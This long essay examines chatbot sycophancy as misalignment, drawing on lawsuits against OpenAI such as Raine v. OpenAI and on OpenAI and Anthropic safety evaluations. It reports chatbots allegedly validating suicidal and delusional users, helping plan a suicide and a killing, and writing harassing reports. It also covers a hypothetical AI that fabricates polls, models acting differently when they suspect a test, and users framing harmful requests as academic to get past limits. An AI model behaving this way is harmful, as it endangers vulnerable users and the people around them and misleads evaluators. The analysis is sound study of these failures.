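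A chatbot that distinguishes people's interests from their wishes could become overbearing, because it would be deciding what is good for them. One of Shah and colleagues' examples of misalignment is an AI system that persuades city planners to adopt its layout, fabricates polls that show public support and hides the complaints, because it believes people would agree "if they knew better". But a chatbot can decline to endorse a plan without deceiving anyone or taking the decision away from the user. If it told the man that it was worried and that he should speak to his doctor first, he would still be free to ignore the advice.

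The distinction works less well for the harasser. The messages might get him into trouble, but it would be strange to object to them mainly for his sake. A better objection is that a chatbot's conduct also has to be acceptable to people other than its user. The developer forbade help with threats to protect people like the harasser's former partner, so a chatbot that does what he wants is misaligned with its developer's wishes.

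### Did the developer get what it rewarded?

A chatbot that flatters people can be acting against its company's intent even if the company rewarded flattery in training, because a reward is a measurement that can favor behavior the company never wanted. Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy is unusual among the failures of language models because it often grows during "the very stage intended to reduce misalignment". Training can amplify raters' slight preference for agreement without anyone deciding that the chatbot should praise a man for stopping his medication.

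That defence weakens once the company knows what its reward does. Krueger wrote, in the discussion of his post, that "a known side-effect is not an accident". He dislikes calling such harms accidents, which suggests that nobody could have foreseen them, or misuse, which suggests a villain. Other commenters disputed what "accident" implies. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper, pointed out that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that implied nobody was to blame.

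Evan Murphy, another commenter, proposed calling catastrophic risks from misalignment "recklessness". Bensinger replied that researchers who did not feel reckless would assume the word didn't apply to them, and that the word would shift attention from the AI system to its makers' psychology. "Misalignment" avoids this by describing the model's behaviour and leaving open how much its makers are to blame.

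OpenAI was arguably careless when it released the update to GPT-4o in April 2025, though it apparently did not know how badly the model would behave. But when it restored the March version, GG, a few days later, it knew that this model was too flattering, because Altman had already complained about it.

Google DeepMind's precise definition of misalignment depends on what the designers would endorse, so, oddly, a chatbot seems to become less misaligned the more knowingly its company accepts flattery. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that anyone could then excuse any misbehaviour by claiming that it matched what the model's creators secretly valued.

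However, OpenAI accepted GG's flattery as a side effect without endorsing it. The company kept GG for its other abilities, and its rules still prohibited the model from flattering people. The flattery was therefore still misalignment, but OpenAI could no longer say it was a surprise.

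## How misuse and defective design are argued in court

Lawyers now argue in court over who is to blame for a chatbot's flattery, using older law on defective products. A court has to decide who, if anyone, should pay for an injury, but not whether the model was misaligned. The main case so far is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. They allege that OpenAI sold a dangerous product, and OpenAI answers that Adam misused it.

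### Defective products and misused ones

People who sue a manufacturer in California usually make several kinds of claim at once. In a design-defect claim, they argue that a product is dangerous even when built exactly as planned, as a power saw designed without a guard would be. Liability for such a defect is "strict", meaning the company can owe damages even if it took reasonable care.

California juries can find a design defective under either of two tests. The first is met if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a way the maker intended or could reasonably foresee. The second is met if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits were greater.

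In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company should have told users about a danger. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company was careless, for instance by cutting short its safety tests.

The company can reply that the user misused the product, but lawyers and AI companies use that word differently. Google DeepMind's definition requires an intention to cause harm. In law, a man who stands on a washing machine to change a light bulb has misused it, although he means no harm. In California, his misuse clears the manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and was therefore the sole cause of the injury. People do stand on washing machines, so the manufacturer has to allow for what lawyers call foreseeable misuse.

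Foreseeable misuse can still reduce damages. California juries have divided fault between the maker of a defective product and a careless user since a 1978 ruling by the state's Supreme Court. If a jury put a family's loss at $10 million and found the company 70 per cent at fault and the dead user 30 per cent, the family would receive $7 million.

The calculation changes if the user killed someone else. Suppose the victim's family has lost $4 million in financial support and the jury values the loss of her companionship at $6 million. It finds the chatbot company 40 per cent at fault and the killer 60 per cent. The victim did nothing wrong, so there is no share to deduct for her. If the killer has no money, the company could have to pay the whole $4 million but only 40 per cent of the $6 million, a total of $6.4 million. The company might also owe nothing, because a court can treat the killing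 as the real cause of the harm if nobody could have foreseen it.

### What the Raines allege

The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, makes seven claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each argued as both strict liability and negligence. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and the harm Adam himself could have sued over if he had lived.

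Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety. His parents allege that it validated whatever he expressed, including his most self-destructive thoughts, and drew him away from his family. When he said that life was meaningless, it allegedly replied that this "makes sense in its own dark way". They also allege it later helped him plan his death. Their case therefore involves both validation and help with a task. The invented self-harm case would involve both if the chatbot had also echoed the man's despair.

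The Raines blame the design of GPT-4o. They say OpenAI chose several features to make users dependent: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, a habit of prolonging conversations, constant availability, and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update that it soon withdrew for being too flattering, so that update cannot have contributed. In his last two weeks he was probably talking to the late-March version, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew the update.

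In their complaint, the Raines also object to changes in OpenAI's Model Spec. They allege that OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse outright when users asked about self-harm. In May 2024, they say, OpenAI instead told it to give users "a space" to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", while also telling it not to encourage self-harm. They call these instructions contradictory. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly took self-harm off its list of prohibited content and asked only for extra care in risky situations. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

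The timing does not prove that the rule change caused the increase, since a boy whose condition was getting worse might have written more anyway. OpenAI also can't easily be faulted just for dropping an automatic refusal, because a chatbot that stops talking as soon as someone mentions suicide may leave that person feeling more alone, and clinicians generally recommend acknowledging distress. The family's better argument is that a model instructed to keep listening, and already inclined to agree, needed more protection against agreeing with something harmful.

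Their lawyers describe ChatGPT as "functioning exactly as designed". This helps them in court, because evidence that a company consciously disregarded a danger can lead to punitive damages. But if OpenAI's designers endorsed the habit that led ChatGPT to validate Adam's despair, the model was not misaligned under Google DeepMind's precise definition. A jury can still find the design defective, whether or not the company wanted the behaviour.

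### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI argued that to the extent anything could be called a cause of Adam's death, the cause was wholly or partly his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says Boy's Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong* quotes the passage and the family's response. At this stage, defendants commonly list every defence they might need, because a court may not let them raise one later. The near-synonyms are probably more a legal precaution than a considered theory of what Adam did.

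OpenAI relied heavily on its user agreement. According to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, the agreement barred teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and all users from bypassing its safeguards or using it to discuss suicide or self-harm. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that OpenAI also cited a clause in which users agree not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. The agreement may be a weak defence against this family in particular, because California generally lets a minor cancel a contract, or his heirs cancel it if he dies.

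The rest of the answer was about causation. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he asked for help had ignored him. The company concluded that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

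Both sides can use the 100 referrals. OpenAI can say that its safeguards worked and that Adam disregarded them. The family can say that the system identified the danger more than 100 times and kept talking in a way that made it worse. If the family is right, the harm cannot be a mistake in Google DeepMind's sense, because the model had the facts it needed. The number of referrals is also weak evidence of what the model said between them. A model can recommend a helpline and endorse the user's hopelessness in the same message, much as some chatbots have offered crisis services while approving a user's dangerous choice.

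The public cannot yet settle this by reading the conversations. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family quoted selectively and that OpenAI submitted the full transcripts to the court under seal. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision.

Unforeseeability looks like the hardest part of the misuse defence to prove. OpenAI evidently expected users to talk about suicide, because it had written rules for how ChatGPT should respond. It also expected teenage users, because it allowed people to use the service from the age of 13 with a parent's permission. The company could argue more narrowly that it did not foresee someone getting round its safeguards so persistently, but people have been doing that to chatbots, often in public, since ChatGPT first appeared. Adam's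 conduct is more likely to count as shared fault than as a complete defence, in which case a jury would have to decide how much fault to assign to a 16-year-old in distress.

The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". An OpenAI developer had recently described the problem in terms closer to Edelson's, calling GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", according to The Decoder. One developer's remark does not commit the company to that view, but it shows how easily people can describe the same conduct as a fault in the model or in its user.

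### Whether the words or the design did the harm

OpenAI also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law under which a website is not legally the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If one user defames another on a forum, the victim can sue the author but generally not the forum. The law was written for message boards, and it is uncertain whether it protects a company whose own software wrote the words, as the law firm Houston Harbaugh explains. OpenAI might argue that ChatGPT's replies derive from text that other people wrote and from what the user typed, but the obvious objection is that nobody else wrote the sentences Adam read.

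Plaintiffs have reason to emphasize sycophancy. A claim that a particular sentence was harmful resembles a claim against a publisher and invites the defence that the First Amendment protects the sentence as speech. If plaintiffs instead claim that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to agree with people, the claim concerns the company's own conduct. The law firm Quinn Emanuel sees a general shift toward reframing claims to avoid Section 230.

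This reframing makes the case harder to prove, because a plaintiff who blames sycophancy has to show that it caused the harm, rather than weak refusal training or permissive rules. The closest evidence OpenAI has published is the clinicians' comparison, which favoured the October 2025 version of GPT-5 over GPT-4o in hard mental-health conversations. This suggests that a safer design was possible by October 2025, though not necessarily in April. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many ways other than sycophancy. California usually bars plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove negligence, but its courts have allowed them as evidence in strict-liability cases.

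### One proceeding for many suits

By November 2025 seven other plaintiffs were asking California's courts to handle their suits together with the Raines'. They included the parents of Zane Shamblin, aged 23, who allege that GPT-4o caused his mental illness and suicide (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). Another was Allan Brooks, whose case resembles the delusion case. He says he had no history of mental illness before ChatGPT drew him into a crisis that damaged his finances and reputation. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". Nobody has suggested that Brooks meant any harm, so a misuse defence would have to rest on how he used ChatGPT rather than on his intentions.

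OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases, and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it for twelve cases in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February. One judge would manage them all, to avoid repeated and possibly inconsistent rulings on the same questions. Murphy also paused the cases until that judge took over, which delayed arguments about whether the complaints were legally sound and any decision on the defences. Later that month, OpenAI asked the public to "reserve judgment" while the facts emerged, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

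At a hearing in July, lawyers expected the proceeding to grow from about two dozen suits to 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). By 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The same article reports that a central question is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, and strict product liability does not cover services. If Schulman agrees, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company was careless.

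The newest suits concern more than GPT-4o and sycophancy. Charbel Habib told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that conversations with ChatGPT had convinced his 15-year-old son Mathias, who died in April 2026, that a person of his character was bound to suffer. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT two months before Mathias died. The family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), also allege that ChatGPT led him into these ideas "unprompted". If so, sycophancy would explain only part of what happened, because Mathias would not have held these ideas before ChatGPT raised them.

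### The states' suits

State governments have brought a different kind of case against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits that share lawyers and long passages of text. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of deceptively promoting harmful products as safe. Their examples of harm include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting with or failing to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

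The attorneys general cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models, along with their imitation of human emotion, as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency. The Raines, by contrast, allege that sycophancy is a defect that contributed to Adam's death, and they must connect it to what ChatGPT told him.

OpenAI can point to its explanation of the April 2025 update, which makes it sound like a measurement error. The states can point to the company's choice of the version that brought users back most often. But they would still have to show that OpenAI wanted users to become dependent, or at least accepted that they would, and that its public statements about safety misled people.

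The misuse defence is weaker when a state sues over deception, because the complaint concerns what the company told the public, and one user's breach of the terms is largely irrelevant to that. OpenAI could still argue that its statements were accurate about ordinary use, and that most of the harms came from people who ignored its rules.

### When the user harms somebody else

The arguments change more sharply when the injured person never used the chatbot. The nearest real counterpart to the harassment case is that of a woman suing as Jane Doe. In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 9 April, she alleges that GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. After she ended the relationship, it allegedly took his side and wrote dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, one of which scored his "integrity"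 at 96 per cent and hers at 26. He allegedly sent such material to her family, friends and professional contacts.

Doe also says OpenAI had warnings. An automated system flagged the man's account in August 2025 for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and shut it down. A staff member reviewed the closure the next day, called it a mistake and restored the account. In November Doe reported him to OpenAI herself. The company allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and a court later found him unfit to stand trial. Doe does not have his chat logs, so her description of what GPT-4o wrote relies on the reports and emails he sent.

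One of Doe's claims is negligent entrustment, which applies when someone gives a dangerous thing to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as car keys to a drunk friend. OpenAI cites the user's misuse as a defence against the Raines, but Doe's claim depends on misuse. Evidence that the man was plainly dangerous makes OpenAI's decision to restore his account look worse. She also claims that GPT-4o's design was defective because it validated whatever delusions users presented.

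In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a bank sued in state court as executor of Adams's estate, while Emily Lyons sued in federal court for Soelberg's. Both plaintiffs cite the same delusion and make nearly the same claims, but OpenAI can argue that Soelberg shared the fault for his own death, which it cannot argue about Adams.

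In the remaining two suits, the user's aim was criminal. In one, a widow says that ChatGPT encouraged the man who killed her husband in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University and helped him plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She answered that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

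People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. California made an exception in 1976 for psychotherapists who learn that a patient means to attack somebody, but whether any state would treat a chatbot company the same way is a new question. OpenAI's argument would be strongest if the shooter asked ordinary questions and hid his purpose, like the harasser who pretends to be writing a stage play. If he revealed it and ChatGPT encouraged him, the words "could not have known" would be true only of OpenAI's staff.

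The North Carolina suit involves sycophancy more directly. ChatGPT allegedly fuelled a woman's delusions about her husband, including that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, it then allegedly wrote a "personalized plan" to help her kill him and escape punishment. Her case resembles that of the invented man whose spiral ends in a request to frighten his wife. OpenAI can point to her criminal intention, and the plaintiff can reply that ChatGPT helped create it.

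| Suit | Person harmed or targeted | Closest invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | The user | Self-harm |
| Brooks | The user | Delusion |
| Soelberg's estate | The user, who had killed his mother | Delusion |
| Adams's estate | The user's mother | Request to frighten a wife, after a spiral |
| Doe | The user's former girlfriend | Harassment, with a delusional user |
| Florida State University | A stranger | Harassment, with the purpose stated or hidden |
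| North Carolina | The user's husband | Request to frighten a wife, after a spiral |

When the user is the victim, OpenAI can cite his breach of the terms, his earlier illness and his share of the fault. Those points help much less against a third party who never accepted the terms, so the two sides argue instead about what the company knew, whether it owed the victim a duty, and whether the user's crime was the real cause. Plaintiffs also describe the user differently. The Raines present Adam as a vulnerable boy using ChatGPT in an ordinary way, while Doe has to present her former boyfriend as someone OpenAI should have stopped.

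### What courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on whether misuse excuses OpenAI in any of these cases. The rulings so far mostly concern procedure or temporary protection. On 13 April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account of Doe's alleged stalker locked until a hearing on 6 May, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. The emergency order did not decide who was liable for what had already happened. On the same day the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the suit by Soelberg's estate. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he doubted that the state case would resolve everything, because it focuses on the killing of Adams and the federal case focuses on Soelberg's suicide.

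The most relevant ruling came in a suit against a different company, Character.AI, which runs a service for chatting with invented characters. A mother sued it over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in a federal court in Florida, let most of her claims proceed. Futurism quotes her finding that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Her holding was narrower than the summary by the mother's lawyers, Tech Justice Law, who describe the decision as holding that the chatbot is a product. Sycophancy is hard to place in either category because it is a design choice that reaches users only as words. The parties settled, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning, and it does not bind the California judges.

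OpenAI has won on its disclaimers once, in a Georgia defamation case. In May 2025 the court found that, given ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable person would take its output for fact, and it counted the company's efforts to reduce false statements as evidence against negligence. A similar record of safety work could help OpenAI against the families' negligence claims. The disclaimer is less useful there, because it covers factual errors and not the risk that ChatGPT will agree with a user who is in danger.

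The families may also need to test the model itself. Once GPT-4o leaves OpenAI's API in January, anyone who wants to measure how readily it agreed with people will need the company's cooperation or a court order.

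## Tests and safeguards for a harm with two causes

Courts decide who pays after somebody has been hurt. To prevent the harm, a chatbot company can restrict the user, change the model, or both. The table shows what the usual safeguards would do in the cases of the harasser, the man in crisis and the man with the mission.

| Safeguard | Harassment | Self-harm | Delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for harmful requests | Can block the request, because he states his purpose | Can catch a stated intention | Usually finds nothing to block |
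| Account review and bans | Stops him on this service only | Cuts off someone who needs help | Punishes someone who meant no harm |
| Age checks | No effect on an adult | Protects minors only | Protects minors only |
| Crisis referral | Does nothing for the woman | Points him to people who can help | Works only if the chatbot notices the illness |
| Rewards and training against sycophancy | Weakens his appeal to loyalty | Weakens the plea not to let him down | Weakens the habit of agreeing |
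| Clearer rules | Add little, since the rules already forbid this | Can say how to respond as well as what to refuse | Can separate the feeling from the belief |
| Safe partial help | Little to offer beyond a refusal | Support without the method | Comfort without agreement |

### Acting on the user

The usual filter is a classifier, a model that identifies dangerous messages so that the company can block them. The safeguards that let Anthropic offer Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone cover cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A frightening letter belongs to neither subject, so the only safeguards against the harasser would presumably be the model's own training and the company's general monitoring.

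Anthropic could also filter for threats, but the filter would block some innocent people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, acknowledges that its hacking filters block some harmless requests because the company chose a wide safety margin. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, published at release.) A filter for threats would have to tell the harasser from a novelist. It would not help the man with the mission, who asked about stopping his tablets, as many patients do for good reasons.

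When OpenAI detects a user planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may tell the police. In 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This policy treats the harasser as a threat and the man in crisis as someone to protect, although both asked the chatbot for help with harm.

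Human reviewers are necessary because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a plan to hurt someone, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. In a million conversations it would flag 95 real plans and about 1,000 innocent conversations, so about one flag in twelve would be right. A company that banned everyone it flagged would mostly ban people who had done nothing wrong. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and clear a dangerous user, as one at OpenAI allegedly did in the Jane Doe case.

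Age checks would have mattered to Adam Raine, who was 16, but not to Allan Brooks, an adult. Anthropic requires users of its consumer app to be 18 or over. OpenAI admits younger users. According to NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?*, it introduced controls on 29 September 2025 that let parents limit what ChatGPT tells their teenagers about subjects such as dieting and risky activities. OpenAI also tests replies to under-18s separately, as the contents of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show.

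A chatbot must recognise a crisis before it can refer someone for help, and the signs may be spread over several conversations. A man might describe his despair on Monday and ask an ordinary-sounding question about a medicine on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy called safety summaries, in which a separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT receives these notes for a limited time if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They resemble the stored memory that can prolong a delusional spiral, but are meant to protect the user. They also help with mistakes in Google DeepMind's sense, because they supply facts missing from the current conversation.

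In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe replies across several conversations improved by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others and by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after. Since no rate can exceed 100 per cent, a 52 per cent improvement means the model had been failing at least a third of the hard harm-to-others cases. The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they would not help the man with the mission unless he began to talk about hurting himself or his wife.

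### Acting on the model

Reducing the weight of users' ratings in training is the most direct response to the problem in the restaurant example. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so dropping the ratings altogether would lose information. A developer could count complaints and ignore praise, but people also complain about candid replies they did not want to hear. If the reward already favoured refusal, reweighting would also do little for the harasser's former partner, and the developer would need new training examples instead.

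OpenAI retrained GPT-5 on sensitive conversations in October 2025. It first wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and checked them with outside clinicians, then trained the model and measured the results. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the models' answers. OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply acknowledges his fear, says "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", and suggests breathing exercises, a doctor and a crisis line.

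That is close to what the man with the mission needed. But the reply, which OpenAI chose to illustrate its training, still validates the user a little. It tells him that his feeling means he is "paying very close attention", which a frightened man could take as praise for watching the sky.

Developers can also give the model rules in the system prompt, which it receives at the start of each conversation. Anthropic's testers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes validated self-harm indirectly, by acknowledging that it can bring relief, in replies that otherwise discouraged it. The model also sometimes agreed with users' fears about seeking help. Before launch, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its consumer app, claude.ai, steering the model away from describing self-harm as effective even when the user does. This partly fixed the problem. An outside company that builds a companion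 app on the same model doesn't get that instruction automatically and has to write its own.

A rule also has to hold throughout a conversation. Anthropic's policy experts noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. They found it somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate, such as presenting it as an academic exercise.

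Developers increasingly train models to help safely where they can instead of refusing outright. OpenAI calls this safe completion. The model declines the dangerous part of a request and answers the rest with care. This suits the man in crisis, who needs a conversation but should not get a method. It is less useful with the harasser. A chatbot could decline to write his messages and ask about the break-up, but helping him write a milder message would still give him another way to reach a woman he wants to frighten.

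Safe completion can also let some harmful help through. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to give the injection dose a user asked for, then explained in detail how to make the injection safer. Under Anthropic's strict grading, such replies counted as failures, although many of them discouraged drug use. They were the main reason Fable 5.1 answered only 94.67 per cent of single harmful requests safely, compared with 96.34 per cent for Claude Opus 5. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1's figure rose to 99.53 per cent.

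### What OpenAI's tests show

OpenAI retrained GPT-5 in October 2025 and ran the same tests on the August and October versions, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the three kinds of harm. Each score is the share of replies that avoided forbidden content.

| Subject of the test | August 2025 | October 2025 | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% | Harassment |
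| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | Self-harm |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% | Delusion |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50.7% | 97.6% | None |

The failure rate on delusions, psychosis and mania fell by 90 per cent, but on threats and harassment it fell by only 15 per cent. Training a model to stop endorsing delusions evidently did not make it much better at refusing to threaten people. The failures may have had different causes, or OpenAI may have put its effort into mental health.

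The size of the gains needs some caution because OpenAI built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases where its existing models were giving poor replies, so the old model was bound to score badly. The company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It separately estimated that undesirable replies in live conversations about mental health had fallen by 65 per cent, a large improvement but smaller than the 90 per cent in the test.

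The clinicians' ratings also rank the gains in the opposite order to OpenAI's automated tests. On the automated tests, which used more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, the score rose by 65 points for psychosis and mania, 47 for emotional reliance and 14 for suicide and self-harm. The clinicians found that undesirable replies fell by 39 per cent for psychosis and mania, 42 per cent for emotional reliance and 52 per cent for suicide and self-harm. Both sets of results could be right, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. But the 92 per cent score on the automated test clearly doesn't measure what a psychiatrist would accept.

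OpenAI also estimated that its models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The chart it published with this estimate covers users who ask for instructions. *DelusionEval* found that GPT-5.4, a later model, discouraged harm less often as conversations lengthened. A model can keep refusing to supply a method for hundreds of messages while objecting less strongly to the idea.

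At the time of the April 2025 failure, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI has since addressed this gap by adding emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. By September 2026 it was also testing models with simulated users who have mental-health problems and try to draw out bad replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, also lists a test called MentalHealthBench in its contents.

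### What Anthropic's tests show

For its longer tests, Anthropic also simulates users. Its policy experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. These are the results for suicide and self-harm from September 2026.

| Model | In claude.ai | Without a system prompt | Difference |
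|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94% | 60% | 34 points |
| Opus 5 | 90% | 69% | 21 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 90% | 63% | 27 points |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 58% | 42 points |

Fable 5.1 gave a safe reply to 99.3 per cent of single messages on the same subject, far above the 60 per cent. Part of the gap arises because each additional reply is another chance for a lapse. If a model handled 95 per cent of its replies well and its lapses were independent, it would get through ten replies without a lapse only 60 per cent of the time. The margins of error, which reach 14 points, are too wide to rank the models, but the effect of the system prompt is large in all four.

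Anthropic's automated behavioural audit comes closer to testing both causes of harm together. An investigator model plays users, writes system prompts and invents situations for the model under test, in about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios. A judge model scores every session on several dozen kinds of behaviour, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for encouraging harm as well as for honesty. A single transcript can therefore count as both cooperation with misuse and sycophancy. The scores depend heavily on which scenarios Anthropic chose, so they are useful mainly for comparing models.

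In September 2026 the audit found that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, cooperated with misuse slightly more than Opus 5. It was also more likely to accept users' unproven claims that they had permission for something harmful. Its overall score for misaligned behaviour was slightly worse than Opus 5's but better than Mythos 5's and Sonnet 5's. Anthropic lists several blind spots in the audit, including limited coverage of very long conversations, where delusional spirals develop.

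A more awkward limitation is that models can often tell when they are being tested. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the audit of Mythos 5.2, released in November. An AI judge, using evidence about the model's internal activity, found that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic reported these figures, but cheema objects that it gave little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model flatters people less when it suspects a test, audits will understate how much it flatters the public.

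A company has less temptation to choose flattering tests when it is testing a rival's models. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in summer 2025. Engadget reported that Anthropic had concerns about potential misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but not of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and that it found some sycophancy in every model it tested except o3. That o4-mini was somewhat sycophantic but raised no particular concern about misuse is a good reason to score the two separately. All of these models are now old, and one exercise is not regular outside testing.

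### What reducing sycophancy costs

Making a model less agreeable may also make it disagree with true statements. Buchan's experiments with a small Llama model show how this can happen. Buchan used activation steering, which changes a network's internal activity while it writes. Buchan recorded the activity when the model was about to agree and when it was about to disagree, averaged each set, and added the difference between the averages to push later replies towards disagreement.

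At the highest steering strength that still produced coherent replies, the model's agreement on topics where it had sided with everybody fell from 93 to 9 per cent. But its agreement with true statements also fell by about a fifth, to 72 per cent, and it became less willing to affirm that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism. Steering affected both agreement on matters of fact and agreement to please, even though the two produced clearly different patterns inside the network. Buchan leaves open whether more precise methods would do better. He also cites research in which steering a model on something unrelated to safety changed how often people could get round its safeguards, so a developer who steers against flattery should test refusals again afterwards.

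Telling a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable. Bhalla and Gligorić put such an instruction before contested yes-or-no questions and found that it helped some models a little and made others more sycophantic. It helped least when users sounded most certain, which is when models gave way most. Showing the model ten worked examples was much more effective. In each example, the model noted what the user was suggesting, considered how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and reasoned from general knowledge before replying. On a scale where 0 means that the user's view makes no difference, this lowered Llama 4 Scout's score from 0.97 to 0.07 for users who sounded moderately sure. The model had been about nine times as likely to choose an answer when the user leaned towards it, and became about 1.2 times as likely.

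Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite problem. It already tended to resist users on these questions, and with the worked examples its score reached −0.37 when users sounded certain, meaning it chose an answer less than half as often when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it. It was still responding to the user's opinion rather than the question. A chatbot like this might talk the man in crisis out of a sensible plan to see a doctor.

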